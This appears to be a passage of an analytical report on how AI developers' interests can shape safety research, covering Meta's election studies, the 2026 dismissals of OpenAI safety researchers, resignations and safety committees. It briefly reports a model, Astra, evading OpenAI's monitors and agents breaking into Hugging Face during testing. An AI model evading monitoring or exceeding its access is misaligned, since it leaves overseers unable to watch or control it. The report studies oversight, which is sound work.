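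The simplest way for a company to influence the evidence is to keep a bad result private. Technology companies routinely learn about harm because their products record what users do. Their researchers usually need permission to publish. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite documents that four Meta employees gave to Congress. The employees alleged that the company deleted evidence of harm to children using its virtual-reality products, and that its lawyers advised researchers not to collect such data. Meta has said that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

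A second dispute is about how closely Meta's lawyers supervised the research. In written answers to the US Senate, Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, said that lawyers reviewed work on sensitive subjects at every stage, from planning to sharing the findings. Meta denies that lawyers could approve or reject projects and says that they never edit results. If Sattizahn is right, some findings were never produced, and even someone who read every finished report wouldn't know what was missing.

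Companies can also publish only their successes. One paper by Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper by Facebook on a measure that failed, although the company has had hate speech on its platform since it began and has surely tried many measures against it. They suspect that the published measure was the first to give a good result, like the one reassuring test out of five in the invented example. The company had also acted during a surge of hate speech, which might have subsided anyway.

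A study's design can also cause it to miss a real harm. In experiments on social media, people usually give it up for a few weeks, but any harm may have built up over years and may not disappear so quickly.

The choice of statistical test matters too. When Meta studied its products' benefits to well-being, it accepted a looser standard of evidence than usual. A later study with outside academics used a strict standard, which corrects for chance findings when many outcomes are tested. Leaving the platform appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, a result that would have passed the conventional test but failed after the correction. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think this contrast shows how standards can favour the company. But the looser standard for benefits is the more doubtful choice, because the correction was good practice and the academics had the final say over the later study's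 methods.

These examples show that what a company stands to gain can influence research, but not how often it does. Bak-Coleman and colleagues chose them to illustrate an argument, and leaks tend to expose the worst cases. The value of *d*, the share of adverse findings that a company turns into reassuring ones, remains unknown.

### The 2020 election studies with Meta

The academics who studied the 2020 US election with Meta did more than most to keep the company's interest from influencing their work. Meta's researchers started the partnership by approaching Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who recruited 15 more academics. The group studied whether Facebook and Instagram affected voters' knowledge, beliefs and hostility towards the other side.

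Facebook (2020), now Meta, promised that the team would register its plans in advance and publish in journals that anyone could read. People could then check that it "didn't hide any of the results". The company also invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, to watch the project and comment publicly on it.

Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company. They proposed the questions and designs, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. Meta could not censor the findings, and the academic lead authors had final say over the text. Several of the academics were long-standing critics of the company.

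The first four papers appeared in July 2023 in *Science* and *Nature*. One of them mapped which political news conservatives and liberals saw. The other three described experiments that changed the feeds of consenting users for three months around the election:

- In one experiment, people saw posts in order of time, newest first, instead of in the order chosen by Facebook's algorithm. The amount of content from untrustworthy sources rose by about 69%, from a low base of 2.6% of the feed, while uncivil posts fell by 43%.
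- In another, people no longer saw posts that others had reshared. They saw much less political news, and they came away knowing less about the news.
- In a third, people saw fewer posts from sources that shared their politics.

None of the changes had a clear effect on political polarisation. Stroud and Tucker suggested this might be because three months was too short, the platforms had already been around for many years, or people also get political information elsewhere.

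Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, drew a broader conclusion, writing that the studies added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. *Science* objected to this reading, and Wagner agreed with the journal. Hardly anyone had claimed that social media was the sole cause, so ruling that out added little. Meta had wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out, but held it back after Stroud and Tucker protested.

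After observing more than 500 hours of meetings and interviewing 41 people, Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy. But he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not think others should copy it. Hendrix (2023) asked him to explain in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

Meta had refused to let the academics invent new features that might reduce polarisation, so they could only remove or rearrange what was already there. Only Meta's staff could handle raw data about individual users, while the academics checked the code and watched analyses on a shared screen. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. After *Science* had accepted one paper, an academic regretted not having data on who follows whom, and a Meta researcher replied that this would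 have been possible. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

The order of publication was also open to two interpretations. Meta's researchers expected the experiments to show the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing those papers first. Experiments are quicker to analyse, which is a good scientific reason for the advice, but this order also meant that the project's first headlines were favourable to Meta.

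None of this fits well with Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), which describes the academics as having "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". The quarrel over Clegg's statement suggests that their intellectual independence was real, but they had much less control over the data and the platform.

### The dispute over Facebook's emergency changes

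The limits of that control became clearer in September 2024, when *Science* published a letter by Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues about the experiment with time-ordered feeds. The letter, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), pointed out that Facebook had made 63 temporary changes to its normal feed around the election. The company called these changes "break-glass" measures and meant them to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud, among other things. The original paper had not reported them.

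This mattered because the paper had compared the time-ordered feed with the normal one, and had found about 41% less untrustworthy content in the normal feed. If Facebook had cleaned up the normal feed during the experiment, the algorithm would look better than it usually was. To estimate the size of the effect, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate set of Facebook data, in which the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% around the time of the changes.

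If that drop applied in full to the experiment, the normal feed would ordinarily have held only about 22% less untrustworthy content than the time-ordered feed, instead of 41% less. This calculation is very rough because Bagchi and colleagues counted links to unreliable news outlets, while the original paper counted all posts from users with repeated violations, and the two periods did not match exactly. A surge of false claims after the election could mean that the changes had a larger effect than the estimate suggests.

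The emergency changes might also have skewed the finding on polarisation. If they had already made the normal feed calmer, switching to a time-ordered feed would have made less of an improvement. Nobody has shown that this happened.

Jackson (2024) reports in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* that the researchers stood by their methods and results, and said they had always described the question as more complicated than Meta did. They had also warned in their paper that a different ranking system might give different results. Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, ran an editorial to alert readers to the problem but saw no need for a correction. Meta replied that it had been open with the researchers about what it was doing, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, which reposted a Wall Street Journal report.

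The same newspaper had reported on some of the changes in October 2020, but the public still lacks a full list with dates. A leaked memo from a congressional committee describes only 12 of the 63. Some of those 12 ended in late November or early December, before the experiment ended, so the normal feed probably changed more than once while the researchers were measuring it.

Two of the project's academics, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), later defended its independence in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*. They agreed that companies have too much power over data but rejected the charge that they had let Meta control how the study defined and coded its variables. The *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* answered that relying on a platform's own categories makes findings hard to replicate, and repeated that the original papers never mentioned the emergency changes.

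The team did eventually address the subject, however, in a later paper from the same project. It found that exposure to misinformation generally dropped in periods of intense moderation, the Annenberg School for Communication reports. David Lazer told Northeastern Global News that the emergency measures "had pretty dramatic effects". Academics controlled by Meta would be unlikely to have published this, because it suggests that Facebook could reduce misinformation when it chose to.

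Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the changes to fitting factories with air filters only while someone measures their pollution. The comparison captures the problem for the experiment but unfairly implies that Facebook meant to influence the study. No one has produced evidence of that, and Facebook had an obvious reason to act after the election.

The case is therefore better evidence of what readers can't see than of dishonesty. Registering the study in advance bound the researchers, but it did not oblige Facebook to report changes to its own platform. Despite an official observer and expert reviewers, four years passed before the criticism appeared in *Science*. AI testing has the same weakness. An outside assessor who reaches a model through the developer's servers depends on the developer not to change the model or its filters during the test, or to disclose any changes.

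Some researchers have since run experiments without the platform's permission. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used their own tool to reorder people's feeds on X for ten days, and they did find an effect on hostility between the parties. Their result doesn't contradict the Meta papers, because they studied a different platform and a different change, but it suggests that the small effects in those papers may not hold for social media in general.

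### Objections to discounting

The more of the evidence readers can check directly, the less a company's involvement should make them doubt a finding. The oldest objection to considering the company's involvement at all is that judging a claim by its origin is a fallacy, which philosophers call the genetic fallacy. It would be a mistake to argue that a model must be dangerous because its maker says it is safe, and readers who can check an argument themselves, as they can with a mathematical proof, don't need to know who wrote it. But most of a safety report is testimony, in which the developer says that it ran certain tests and saw certain results. Whether that is good evidence depends on how likely the developer would have been to say the same thing if the model were unsafe.

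Others object, with much truth, that the people inside a developer know best. Hatheway writes that companies or other private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and that most researchers able to evaluate the leading models work for the companies that build them. Wagner was impressed by Meta's researchers, who readily offered advice on methods. Companies have also often been the first to discover a danger. Bak-Coleman and colleagues mention the asbestos makers and Exxon, which accurately forecast global warming.

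Skill reduces mistakes, but it can't make up for unpublished results. The invented example can be extended to compare the effects of skill and bias. Suppose a skilled developer's own tests wrongly reassure in only 5% of unsafe cases, a less expert outsider's do so in 30%, and both give a reassuring result for 95% of safe models. A reassuring report from an honest outsider raises the probability that a model is safe to about 88%. One from the developer raises it to 98% if the developer is honest, 94% if it turns one in ten adverse findings into reassuring ones, and only 81% if it turns half. A skilled developer with a mild bias is therefore a better guide than an honest but less expert outsider. The objection works against ignoring developers' research altogether, but it fails if the bias is large.

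Developers also say that they need their products to be safe, and they publish findings that embarrass them, such as Astra's evasion of OpenAI's monitors and the gap in Anthropic's filters. A company that sells a dangerous product may suffer for it later, so it has good reason to want to know the truth, but it may not want to share what it learns. The asbestos makers and Exxon knew their products were dangerous and kept quiet, because no remedy would have preserved their profits.

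An adverse finding is better evidence of candour when the developer has no easy way to fix the problem, because a company that announces a flaw together with its repair gives up little and may gain a reputation for care. The number of adverse findings a developer publishes is also weak evidence of candour. In the invented example, the developer that turned half of its adverse findings into reassuring reports still published 275, and anyone reading them would have thought it admirably frank. To judge its candour, readers would need to know how many it had to begin with.

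The last objection is that critics have interests and convictions as well. An organisation that raises money by warning about AI may find danger too easily, and its funders may want it to. The same calculation applies to such critics, except that they gain from alarm. Even people without money at stake can overstate a case against a company. ANU Reporter (2024), an Australian university's magazine, wrote of the Facebook dispute that an investigation suggested Meta had adjusted its algorithms "to manipulate the study results". Bagchi and colleagues had warned only that a company could conceivably do this.

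Still, a critic who exaggerates usually can't prevent others from examining the same evidence, whereas a developer decides who gets access to an unreleased model. Heiss and Freiling make this point about social media, where a company's exclusive control of the data limited opportunities to repeat the election studies. A developer's distortion is therefore likely to go unnoticed for longer.

When both sides of a dispute have something to gain, readers can give more weight to what they agree on. In the Facebook dispute, both the critics and academics who had worked with Meta found that exposure to untrustworthy news fell when the emergency changes came in. The two groups used different data and had different reputations to defend, so their agreement is more convincing than either group's finding alone.

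## Hiring, departures and dismissals of safety researchers

A developer can influence what its safety research finds, without altering any results, by choosing who does the research. As their employer, it also affects what those researchers dare to say about their work. When one of them leaves, outsiders often take the departure as a sign of how the company treats safety, sometimes wrongly.

### Selecting researchers whose methods suit the company

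People who distrust company research tend to assume that money changes scientists' conclusions. Industry scientists resent this assumption. Three of them called the distrust "peculiar and seemingly illogical" because scientists in companies, universities and government come from the same universities and often the same laboratories.

Holman and Bruner (2017) quote that complaint in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* and show that it is incomplete. A company can bias a whole field even if every scientist in it stays honest, as long as the scientists disagree about methods and the company can choose among them.

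Their example is a group of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about how to test these drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded the quicker method. When Winkle noticed that the drugs might have deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth remained enthusiastic, published a great deal with the companies' money, and chaired a conference they had convened on how the US Food and Drug Administration should judge such drugs.

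The quick method became standard even among researchers who took no company money. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands. But Morganroth had recommended the same methods before the companies paid him, and company-funded researchers helped lead the trial.

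Holman and Bruner also built a computer model to rule out the possibility that the money had influenced the scientists unconsciously. In each run, 20 simulated scientists choose between giving a drug, which works 45% of the time, and withholding it, which works 50% of the time. They test whichever option they think is better, share their results and revise their beliefs by Bayes' theorem. Their methods differ, so some overstate the drug's success rate. The company pays for extra trials by any scientist whose methods overstate it by more than three percentage points.

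The extra trials give that scientist's results more weight with colleagues. They also spread the scientist's methods, because each newcomer copies an existing member and is more likely to copy one who runs more trials. If all 20 scientists ran 75 trials a round, each would have a 5% chance of being copied by the next newcomer. Paying for another 100 trials by one of them would raise that scientist's chance to about 11%.

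The more the company spent, the less often the scientific community settled on the right answer. Public funding made the community do even worse if it went to the most productive scientists, since company money had made some of them productive. When the scientists all used the same methods, the company had nobody to favour and the effect disappeared.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues think technology companies influence academic research in this way. An AI developer has even more control over its own safety team because it hires the members directly. Outsiders don't know whether developers use that control to favour researchers who find fewer dangers.

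### An example with 100 studies

As an example with invented figures, suppose a developer's staff carry out 100 safety studies. Some of the researchers probe a model for weeks and report anything suspicious, and they raise a warning in 30% of their studies. The others use standard tests and want clear evidence before they call something dangerous, and they raise a warning in 10% of theirs.

Suppose one group of safety researchers produces 30 warnings per 100 studies and another produces 10. If each group does 50 studies, they produce 20 warnings in total, 15 from the first group and 5 from the second. If the developer prefers the second group and gives it 80 of the 100 studies, the total falls to 14, with 6 from the first group and 8 from the second. The number of warnings falls even though all the researchers report exactly what they found and nobody has acted in bad faith.

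An evenly staffed developer that changed three in ten of its warnings into reassurances would also publish 14 warnings. An investigator could detect those changes by comparing the developer's reports with its records, but the same comparison would not reveal a shortfall caused by hiring, because the records and reports would agree.

The example doesn't show that 20 is the right number. The stricter group may raise many false alarms, in which case 14 could be closer to the truth. A developer that gains from alarm could also favor the stricter group when hiring. Giving that group 80 studies would produce 26 warnings.

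*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) suggests that it may be possible to detect biased researchers by comparing the statistics of their results with other researchers'. That would take many studies, because a gap between 14 warnings in 100 studies and 20 in 100 could easily be due to chance. A developer that issues a few system cards a year gives outsiders much less to compare.

### Hiring critics and demanding specialists

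A developer can also make its research more self-critical through the researchers it hires. In 2025 Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led a paper, with Jasmine Wang among the co-authors, on monitoring AI models by reading the reasoning they write down. They argued that this opportunity was valuable but fragile. OpenAI employed all three.

Korbak had worked at Anthropic on training language models to behave as intended. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research and one of the first people to notice that models were starting to recognise when they were being tested. Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute and co-led OpenAI's programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

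Korbak then helped find out why it had become harder to monitor Astra and similar models through their written reasoning. OpenAI disclosed this when it released Astra. It might have done so without him, but it had at least hired people known to be concerned about this problem and assigned one of them to work on it.

Employing critics may also help a company to be believed. While still at OpenAI, Korbak wrote publicly that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog quotes an observer who recalled that the three had also defended the company when they thought outsiders were being unfair. Such a defence is more convincing from someone who criticises the company at other times. This fits the food experiments, in which a campaign group's involvement made a company's research seem fairer, although nobody has tested the effect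 with an AI developer's staff.

The benefit lasts only while the critics can stay and keep talking. OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

### The dispute over the OpenAI dismissals

The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026, staff at several developers were discussing new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, proposed that companies avoid these designs. Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar proposal in August. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive and, with OpenAI's authorisation, shared a version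 without company secrets with Greenblatt.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR had brought in Greenblatt to help analyse the agents' logs, and Korbak messaged him on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI's staff disagreed about the investigation's scope. Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little.

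On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the story "confused". Within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source of the leak. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. OpenAI dismissed the three researchers a week later, in separate meetings that all started at 2 p.m.

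Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe different reasons for their dismissals in posts on X and in their letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still changing |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details and never shared intellectual property |
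| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive message by accident |

All three deny giving The Information its story and say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Balesni wrote on X that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests (Associated Press, 2026).

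OpenAI rejects this. In a statement of 9 October, printed in full by The Indian Express (2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond anything in the letter. It said it forgives mistakes made in good faith and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. In a statement quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, it added that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside assessor. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the sole reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access in itself, which makes it less clear what Wang is accused of.

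OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. The researchers say they never got a written explanation. They mention rumours about a board-level memo, and say nobody at OpenAI raised it with them. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and METR declined to comment on the dismissals. Some of the messages were deleted automatically, so perhaps nobody can now check everything that passed between the researchers and Greenblatt.

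The letter went to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to two advisory groups. In it, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its September promise to let outside assessors work inside the company, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to protect open discussion between its staff and outside experts. They also wanted clear written rules for those discussions. OpenAI's research leaders replied that they strongly agreed with the recommendations.

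On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other assessors. The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but it did not. Still, all three thought the terms fell short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo's head of research made a similar complaint in December, and OpenAI said he had misrepresented its offer, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

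### What outsiders can infer from the dismissals

The public statements alone do little to establish why OpenAI dismissed the three researchers. A company would deny punishing its critics whether or not it had done so, and researchers who had broken a rule in good faith would feel as wronged as if they had broken none. Both sides could also be partly right, if the three did break a rule but OpenAI would have overlooked the breach by a less troublesome employee.

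Some of the circumstances favour the researchers. OpenAI removed three prominent internal critics at once, all of whom had been central to its work with outsiders, and it has not described any violation. In April 2024 it had similarly dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He says he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that OpenAI told him it would have just warned him if he had not also sent the board a memo about security. Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI #8* (thezvi) that he had seen no denial of this.

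Other facts favour OpenAI. It had tolerated the researchers' public criticism for some time. 394 OpenAI employees signed Wang's petition for slower AI development, so signing it cannot be what singled her out. Three days before the dismissals, OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it had done badly in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. A company determined to silence its safety staff would be less likely to do that. Any developer would also investigate the leak of a valuable design.

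Mowshowitz notes that a company may have legal and ethical reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal. OpenAI's silence is therefore weak evidence against the company, but it also gives outsiders no reason to accept the company's version. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Balesni himself said on X that part of him hopes it was only a badly run investigation by tired and paranoid people.

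None of this shows that any OpenAI safety report is wrong, but it gives stronger reason for concern about future reports, whatever OpenAI's motive was. Assessors depend on employees to know where to look. If employees can't tell which conversations might get them fired, they will probably say less, and readers of the assessors' reports won't know what employees withheld. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside organisations. He is hardly a neutral witness, but OpenAI could do much to answer him by publishing the rules the letter asked for.

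### What staff are free to say

Researchers at technology companies usually sign non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. An early dispute over such approval involved Timnit Gebru, who studied the ethics of AI at Google. In 2020 Google asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take her name off it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Google fired her for refusing, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. The paper came out in March 2021 with her name on it, so readers could judge whether Google's objections were reasonable. Outsiders can't judge the OpenAI dispute in the same way because they can't read the messages involved.

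Until 2024, OpenAI went beyond confidentiality and asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Those who refused stood to lose shares that often made up most of their wealth. The agreements were secret. They became public in May 2024, after Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, refused to sign and described the terms to the news site Vox. OpenAI then said it would release past employees from them.

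The silence of OpenAI's former staff was very poor evidence that they had no serious complaints, because they had the same financial reason to keep quiet whether or not they had any.

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter (text in VentureBeat) calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. One of them, Jacob Hilton, credited OpenAI with dropping the agreements but said that employees might still fear dismissal or a lawsuit, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the signatories accused the company of recklessness but offered few details. That is a fair criticism of the letter as evidence, though the signatories were complaining about confidentiality agreements, which may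 have kept them from saying more.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, protects employees who assess or manage the most serious risks at leading AI developers. Their employers may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people in the company with the authority to deal with it. The Act does not extend this protection to reports made to journalists or private assessors such as METR. An employee who thought a system card misled the public about a catastrophic risk would therefore be much safer telling the attorney general than telling an outside assessor.

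In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argues that the OpenAI dismissals show the danger of leaving oversight to the companies. Koch works with AI whistleblowers and so has a stake in the question. But the gap in the Californian law matters even to someone who sides with OpenAI, because well-meaning employees still need to know what is allowed.

### What a resignation tells outsiders

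Researchers who resign usually give up money, which is some evidence that they mean what they say. It is weaker evidence that they are right, and their reasons for leaving often have little to do with whether the company's findings are accurate.

In February 2026, two researchers announced their departures in the same week. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, citing constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", and planned to study poetry. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because it was putting advertisements into ChatGPT, as Tech Brew (2026) reported. Hitzig's complaint was about a business model, so it would be a mistake to count both departures as warnings about safety.

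Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 was more informative because his complaint was specific to safety. He had led the team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his statement that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Press reports later said that his team had never received the 20% of OpenAI's computing power that the company had promised it, a claim that the company's records could confirm or refute. OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in the same month that Leike resigned.

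David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 major models, resigned in October 2026, in the same week as the dismissals. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI was "failing to achieve the level of care" he thought necessary as it rushed from one launch to the next. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, he also wanted developers to work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection and slower planning. OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

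In the passages quoted there and in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, Robinson criticises OpenAI's pace and optimism. He does not claim in them that the reports were false or that managers had softened them, though he would have been well placed to do so. A reader could reasonably conclude that OpenAI takes too many risks and still believe the test results in its system cards. Robinson had hired a public relations firm, which might make some readers suspicious. He said the decision to speak was his own, and the firm's involvement does not affect whether OpenAI is careful enough.

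Jacob Coxon's resignation was the most widely read of 2026, but he said even less about particular findings. He had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic only that July, and when he left in September he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, not on safety tests.

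Coxon could, however, report what his colleagues believed, and two of them supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. This supports Coxon's alarm about the future. Hubinger also said that current models pose relatively little risk, which supports Anthropic's reports about the present. He was still working at Anthropic when he made both statements, and agreement from current employees is useful because they know the company's current work and have something to lose by criticising it.

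Departures also change who is left to do the research. In the example with 100 studies, suppose half of the stricter researchers resign in protest and the developer doesn't replace them. The stricter researchers who remain would make up a third of the staff, and 100 studies would yield about 17 warnings instead of 20. The resignations might make the public more suspicious while the developer's reports became more reassuring.

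### Staff who move between developers and assessors

Few people know how to test the most advanced models, and they move between the organisations that need them.

| Person | Earlier post | Later post |
|---|---|---|
| Mikita Balesni | Apollo Research | OpenAI |
| Jasmine Wang | UK AI Security Institute | OpenAI |
| Tomek Korbak | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Redwood Research | METR |

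These moves spread expertise. Balesni brought to OpenAI what he had learned at Apollo about models that recognise tests, and Wang had seen how a government assesses developers before she helped a developer argue that its models were safe. An assessor that employs people who used to work for developers is also more likely to know which records to ask for.

The usual worry is that assessors will go easy on a company that might hire them one day, but whether they do should depend on whom the company hires. If developers recruit assessors who have embarrassed them, ambitious assessors have a strong incentive to be thorough. OpenAI's recruitment of Balesni and Wang in 2025 gave assessors that incentive, though the dismissals may have weakened it. OpenAI's reported interest in buying Goodfire, one of the assessors it engaged in November, raises the same worry about a whole organisation. The Information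 reported that Goodfire turned down an offer worth more than $5 billion, which suggests that at least Goodfire was not working towards a sale.

Loyalties can also work against a developer. OpenAI suspected Greenblatt of receiving its secrets, and he now works for METR, which is assessing OpenAI's models. Apollo is also assessing them, weeks after OpenAI dismissed one of Apollo's founding members. Readers who would discount a favourable report because the assessor has former colleagues at the developer should be equally careful with a hostile one. Neither organisation has shown any sign of letting such ties affect its findings, and both have reputations to protect with the other developers they test.

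Agreement between evaluators can be weaker evidence when they share the same training, just as it can when they rely on the same documents. If a developer's researcher, an outside assessor and a government tester all learned the same test in the same place, all three can miss the same danger.

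## Who sits on safety committees and advisory councils

AI developers appoint safety committees, which can stop a model's release, and advisory councils, which can only make recommendations. Companies use words such as "board", "committee" and "council" loosely, so readers can't tell from the name alone which kind a company has appointed.

### Five questions about a safety body

Some of these bodies could change what a developer does, and others are mostly decoration. Five questions help to tell them apart.

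1. **What do its members know?** Someone has to be able to notice that a test was too easy or that a result is missing. Someone should also understand the people a model might harm.
2. **What ties do they have?** Shares, contracts, former jobs and friendships can all make it harder to object.
3. **Who appoints and removes them?** Members will be more careful about annoying the managers they oversee if those managers can replace them.
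4. **What can they order?** They may be able to halt a release, or only to write a memo.
5. **What staff and information do they get?** Part-time members who read only management's summaries will probably repeat management's mistakes.

A good answer to one question can't make up for a very bad answer to another. For example, committee members can't use their power to halt a release if they never hear about the problem.

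### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up its safety committee in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. Altman left the committee that September. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who had joined OpenAI's board a month earlier, became chair and was the only remaining member who did research on AI. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive.

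The committee's present powers date from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. OpenAI accepted conditions from two state attorneys general, set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and in a statement announced in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control of the company, and the committee belongs to the Foundation's board.

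When OpenAI's directors decide a question of safety or security, they may consider only the company's mission of ensuring that very capable AI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' returns. The safety committee can require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a release, and has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. But Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never said which decisions count as matters of safety and security, so outsiders don't know how far this right extends.

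The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit over whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that it had met no pushback. OpenAI stood to gain from testimony that its nonprofit was doing its job, but Kolter was under oath, and other people at OpenAI would know whether the delays had happened.

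His testimony is good evidence that the committee can delay a model. It is much weaker evidence that the committee does so often enough. The public doesn't know which models it delayed or why, and so can't tell whether two formal requests were enough or OpenAI's models warranted many more.

The break-in at Hugging Face also shows the limits of the committee's power over releases, because it happened during testing. The committee's remit covers development too, but OpenAI has not said whether anyone told its members about the agents' message board in May or the alert in June. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident. In September, TechCrunch reported that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and OpenAI did not answer its question about his views.

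#### Staff and information

Kolter attends the company's board meetings and receives "all director information regarding safety and security", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The conditions, as summarized in *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, also let the nonprofit consult the company's models, employees and advanced research.

Somebody has to exercise these generous rights, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee's members serve part-time. The hires reported in CNA's *OpenAI's nonprofit arm names leaders, plans to spend at least $1 billion* were a finance chief and people to run the Foundation's programmes. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures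 safety".

The 2025 agreements require OpenAI to provide people and resources free of charge, so the company could have lent employees to the committee without announcing it. Borrowed staff would be better than none, but they would be checking the work of managers who decide their pay and promotion.

#### Ties and appointments

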